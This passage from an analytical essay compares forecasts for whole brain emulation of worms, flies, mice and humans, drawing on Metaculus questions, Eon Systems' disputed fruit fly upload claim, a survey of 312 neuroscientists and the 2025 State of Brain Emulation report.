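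A likelier explanation is that different people answered the two questions. In October 2025, with only ten forecasters, the median date moved between 2059 and 2063. By August 2026, four more people had joined and the median was 2050. Even with a median of 2050, the chance of arrival before 2030 is only about 7% if the probability is spread evenly over the years up to the median.

The upload forecast also rose when the passage of time should have lowered it. If the 30% of October 2024 reflected a constant yearly chance, a year without an upload should have reduced it to about 25%. The rise to 33% implies that the yearly chance went from under 7% to 9%. Better tools could justify some of this increase. Researchers can now record from the worm's whole brain in real time, whereas earlier methods needed electrodes and could record only about three neurons at once. Andrew Leifer and colleagues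 tested 10,438 pairs of neurons, activating one and recording the other to measure the strength, sign and timing of the connections. However, the measured influences differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also signal outside synapses. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) outlines a plan to observe, control and map the entire worm brain, and presents the worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt". With less than four years left by then, 33% looks too high.

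The worm dates conflict with the human ones as well. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of a full human emulation before January 2042, about two years earlier than the 25% date for the worm model. A human brain has roughly 300 million times as many neurons as a worm's. Perhaps some forecasters expect advanced AI to emulate humans without emulating simpler animals first, or think that nobody will bother to measure a worm's full range of behaviour. But anyone trying to emulate a human would almost certainly practise on small animals first, so the human date is probably too early or the worm date too late.

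### Predicting neurons and mapping mice

Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025* (2023) is a narrower question that avoids the word "upload". It asks whether a model built before 2031 will predict how every neuron in the worm responds when one neuron is stimulated. A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit, modelled on a start-up, that works on problems neither industry nor academia is likely to solve. The question appears to come from a contest, described in *Metaculus Announces Forecasting Tournament*, that was meant to help allocate $50 million among FRO proposals. Forecasting closed at the end of 2023, so the 25% forecast does not reflect later progress.

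On Metaculus' companion question, 15 forecasters gave an 80% chance that, with the same funding, someone would build a device before 2031 that can perturb the worm's neurons and record from all of them at once. If the model depends on that tool, the chance of building the model in time once the tool exists is 25/80, or about 31%. Forecasters therefore expected interpreting the data to be harder than collecting it. The 25% for the model is another reason to doubt the 33% for an upload, because the upload question has an earlier deadline and no guaranteed funding.

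For larger brains, Metaculus's questions are mostly about maps. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) gives a 58% chance that such a map will be public by June 2031. "Exascale" suggests about an exabyte of data, or 10¹⁸ bytes. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that mapping and recording a cubic millimetre of mouse brain produced 1.6 petabytes, and NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* puts the whole mouse brain at about 500 times that size:

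500 × 1.6 petabytes = 800 petabytes = 0.8 exabytes

The question is roughly about mapping a whole mouse brain, although on a strict reading a mouse brain would fall a fifth short of what it requires. A positive result would put mouse researchers about where worm researchers were in 1986, when they knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections. Only five people had forecast a separate set of mouse-brain milestones by October 2025, too few to be very informative. Modeling of the mouse brain is further behind. Asimov Press describes basic models that cover all the neurons of worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, but the mouse has 70 million neurons, and existing models cover only regions of its brain, such as one of 50,000 neurons.

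### Would Eon's fly count?

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the start-up Eon Systems, announced a success that none of these forecasters had expected so soon. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more cautious account of how it works.

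The brain model comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. It has about 140,000 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the inferred neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. Futurism quotes the paper's finding that activating taste neurons in the model correctly predicts which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding.

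Eon connected this model to a simulated body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. After the brain model runs, the software reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. It converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", and controllers already trained to imitate fly movements carry them out. The Eon team chose the conversions by hand. Simulated vision feeds into the brain model but has little effect on what the fly does.

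The table compares the fly with each set of criteria, ignoring for the moment that the Metaculus questions require a worm.

| Criterion | Eon's fly | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Top neuroscientists are satisfied | Several neuroscientists publicly rejected the claim | No |
| Full repertoire at 90% accuracy | A handful of behaviours | No |
| Predicts every neuron's response | Simplified neurons, with no test of every response | No |
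| Exascale connectome | Uses an existing fly map | No |
| Manifold: the scanned animal was trained | No training reported | No |
| Manifold: the scan was simulated | Yes, in simplified form | Yes |
| Manifold: the simulation shows the learned behaviour | None shown | No |
| Manifold: published in a peer-reviewed journal | Social media and a company blog | No |
| Kaufman: models match two trained groups and can learn | One generic fly with no rule for learning | No |

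The 91% figure shows how much the worm question depends on the meaning of "full". Andregg does not explain how it was measured, and Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure. Even if it is correct for the behaviours in the demonstration, such as grooming and feeding, the body cannot yet escape from a threat. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly objects that a trained body can turn even random signals into fly-like movement, and would require the model's internal activity to match a real fly's. The worm question has the same weakness if its 90% covers only behaviour, because a well-trained body could account for much of the match.

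Andregg has defended the claim by saying that there are levels of uploading. But if a partial upload counts, Shiu's model already counted in 2024, before it had a body.

Eon might fail Kaufman's test even if it scanned a trained fly. Its method estimates the strength of each connection by counting synapses. If flies learn by making existing synapses stronger or weaker, as Kaufman believed worms do, two flies with the same wiring but opposite training would produce identical models.

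## Expert estimates of 2025 and 2026 compared with the platforms

### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 expected the first human emulation about fifty years later than Metaculus users do. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked them how brains store long-term memories and when whole brain emulation would arrive. The median dates were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

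Most of the 312 respondents were not memory specialists. The team contacted 273 researchers because they had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 33 replied (12.1%). It also contacted 3,830 people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied (7.3%). Only 230 people finished the survey. These response rates are low, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered $20 or $75 for about 20 minutes' work, so people with strong views on emulation had no special reason to reply. In a preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, and two of them hold posts at organisations that preserve brains or bodies. If these ties affected the survey, they probably made the estimated dates earlier.

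The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour is "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". A copy without the original's memories would fail that test, so the definition describes an upload, the fifth level on the Roadmap's scale. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of "at least one member" would have existed.

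On extracting memories, the paper gives only respondents' probabilities, though some news reports have presented the results as dates for extraction. The median estimate was a 41% chance that an ideally preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents neither group well.

The typical respondent had a fairly narrow range for the worm, with a 10% date of 2035 and a 90% date of 2055. The range was 2045 to 2095 for the mouse and 2075 to 2200 for a human. Each date is the median of individual answers, so the ranges show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed.

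Respondents had to pick from a list that ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095 and then offered 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". A median depends only on the order of the answers, so "never" can count as later than 2200. About 10% of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening.

Respondents' 90% dates are hard to reconcile with their other answers. They were asked whether a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings from its cells would be enough, in theory, to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. Their median probability was only 62%, and it was 40% if the recordings came only from other animals of the species. Someone who thinks emulation has a 62% chance of being possible with such good data should usually answer "never" when asked for a 90% date, yet the median answer for a human was 2200. Many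 respondents probably assumed that emulation was possible and then estimated how long it would take, as Sandberg's model does. If so, and if the chance that it is possible is 62%, the 50% date for a human moves from 2125 to about 2180.

Expertise made little measurable difference. The engram researchers' median estimate for decoding memories was 30%, against 50% for the COSYNE group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey included so few engram researchers that it could easily have missed a real effect. This comparison did not cover dates, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues included the 50% dates in a wider analysis of correlations with self-rated expertise and reported no notable effect on them.

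### Estimates from people who work on emulation

People who work on emulation give much earlier dates. Philip Shiu, whose fly model Eon used, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with three others. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, bees and small fish, could arrive "within the decade", and that a project to build one would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The summary also lists work for donors to fund, at prices from $100,000 to over $10 billion, so the five have some reason to make success look close.

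They consider experimental data the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Max Schons, the report's project lead, writes in the Asimov Press essay that even the best recordings described as whole-brain capture about half of an immobilised worm's neurons and less than a third of a crawling worm's.

The mouse is far harder, with 500 times as many neurons as a fly and 10,000 times the brain volume. Microscopes can record from an area only a few millimetres wide, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons estimates that sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical experiments sample a million neurons about 20 times a second. That gives 20 million measurements a second, about 1/700 of the rate needed for a mouse and 1/860,000 of the rate needed for a human.

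The projected date for recording a whole brain depends heavily on which trend is extended. According to the summary, data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, researchers could record a whole mouse brain in about 2066 and a whole human brain in about 2110, not far from the survey's dates. But in the full report, recording bandwidth has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or fifteenfold per decade, which would give 2049 for the mouse and 2075 for the human, close to Metaculus's date. The matches are partly luck, and physical limits would probably stop either trend before then. Still, anyone who thinks an emulation requires recording every neuron has good reason to expect a long wait.

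The report suggests getting around this by inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which researchers can study in dead tissue. Schons calls the approach speculative, but any early date for a mammal depends on something like it. In the Asimov Press essay, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or similar animal in three to eight years. If that succeeds, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Nobody has committed that money, so the figures are closer to a plan for a well-funded programme than to a forecast.

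Mapping the mouse brain's wiring could by itself delay a mouse emulation. Schons thinks new methods could produce a map in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a 2026 collection of views from researchers at MIT, gives an estimate of another 10 to 15 years, which would mean a map between about 2036 and 2041.

An Allen Institute article of 21 May 2026 describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and repeats the estimate of three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish. The article reports on the same study and quotes Schons and Arkhipov, so it is not an independent estimate. It also says scientists now see human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", which goes well beyond what the surveyed neuroscientists thought. The 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition is not independent either, because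 it relies on Schons's dates for a world without AGI. It adds the minimum delay of about a year between AGI and emulation.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives median dates unless it states otherwise. A dash means that there is no separate date.

| | Roadmap and Sandberg's model | Survey (10% to 90% dates) | 2025 report and Schons | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | – | 2045 (2035 to 2055) | – | 33% chance of an upload before 2030; 2050 for a model with 90% accuracy |
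| Fly | – | – | 2029 to 2034 | – |
| Mouse | One or two decades before a human | 2065 (2045 to 2095) | 2030s, or ten years later | – |
| Human | Before mid-century (Roadmap); 2064, if ever (Sandberg) | 2125 (2075 to 2200) | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | 2073 (Metaculus); about 2050 (Manifold, six traders) |
| What counts as success | A working model at whatever level of detail proves sufficient | Behaviour indistinguishable from the original's | An accurate but generic brain | Differs by question; unclear for Metaculus's human date |

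The surveyed neuroscientists are more pessimistic about emulation than the platforms' users in some rows, but not all. They expect a worm emulation in 2045, five years before the Metaculus median for a model with 90% accuracy. In October 2025, the difference was 14 to 18 years. However, they give only a 10% chance of a worm emulation by 2035, while Metaculus users gave a 33% chance of an upload before 2030.

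### Why the human dates are fifty years apart

The two forecasts for human brain emulation differ in shape as well as in date. The typical neuroscientist gives a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, while Metaculus users give about 50%. By 2200 the neuroscientist's figure is higher, at 90% compared with just under 75%. If probability rises evenly between the known dates, the two forecasts are equal in about 2150. Neuroscientists appear to expect slow but nearly certain success, while Metaculus users allow for both a quick breakthrough and permanent failure.

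The survey's answer format accounts for some of this. It offered no year between 2095 and 2125, so a respondent who thought 2112 most accurate had to round up by 13 years. An answer of 2125 could stand for anything from 2110 to 2137, which puts the gap between 37 and 64 years. The near-certainty about 2200 also looks doubtful, given the 62% answer on whether emulation is possible even in theory. Correcting for that would widen the gap to more than a century, because Metaculus's median already allows for "never". There is good evidence that the method affected the survey's dates, but it may have made the disagreement look smaller than it is.

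In principle, expected help from advanced AI could explain the whole gap. Metaculus users place a quarter of their probability before 2042. If all of it comes from people who expect AI to solve the problem, removing it and rescaling the rest moves the median from 2073 to about 2140, later than the survey's. The shift is this large because the forecast spreads its probability thinly over the years after 2073, so small changes to the early part move the median a lot.

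Other forecasts support this explanation only in part. Metaculus users give uploading almost no chance of arriving before AGI, so almost all of the probability they assign to early dates must assume that AGI comes first. However, they give uploading only a 4.5% chance of arriving within five years of AGI, which suggests they do not expect AI to solve the problem quickly. An early forecast also does not have to assume that AI will speed up the whole process much. Schons reaches the late 2040s while doubting that it will, because the work involves handling tissue and many steps have to happen in order.

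The neuroscientists' assumptions about AI are also unclear, since none of the survey's six sections was about it. They answered in 2024, before much of the recent progress, and might give earlier dates now. A forecast that ruled out AGI would be a better test, but the only one is the Manifold market whose traders seem to have ignored its rules. However, the commenter there who had published on emulation wrote that they had become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before AGI.

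Definitions probably matter too, though nobody can say by how much. The survey required a match with a particular brain. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to combine data from many animals, and considers copying a whole identity a further, more speculative step. If a generic brain would satisfy Metaculus's question, its date should be earlier than the survey's for that reason alone, but this is a guess without the resolution criteria. Some neuroscientists also commented that "emulation" was ambiguous, so they may not all have applied the survey's strict definition. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, says that researchers have not agreed on what "good enough" means.

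Metaculus's two worm forecasts give a rough idea of how much wording and the choice of forecasters can together change a forecast. The 33% chance of an upload before 2030 implies a median of about 2033 if the yearly rate stays the same. That is at least 26 years before the October 2025 median for the model with 90% accuracy. This gap, between forecasts on one site and for one animal, is half the size of the human gap.

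Expert estimates clearly depend on who is asked. Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists all know the field, but their dates for human emulation are more than 75 years apart. People who choose to work on emulation probably think it can succeed soon, while general neuroscientists may never have thought about how to do it. Davy Deng, another doctoral student in the McGovern Institute article, reports that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when whole brain emulation is mentioned, while people in Boston give suspicious looks. If Metaculus attracts more people who are enthusiastic about emulation, that would help explain its earlier date, but there is no good data on who its 173 forecasters are.

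The estimates differ most in the time they put between emulating a worm and emulating a human. The neuroscientists' median dates are 80 years apart. On Metaculus the gap is about 40 years using the worm upload question and 23 or less using the 90% question, while Schons puts only about 15 to 20 years between a fly and a human. The short gaps make sense if scaling up a method that works on small brains mostly takes money and machines, but the recording data so far favour the view that each larger brain needs its own way of finding out what its neurons do, which would make the long gap more plausible.
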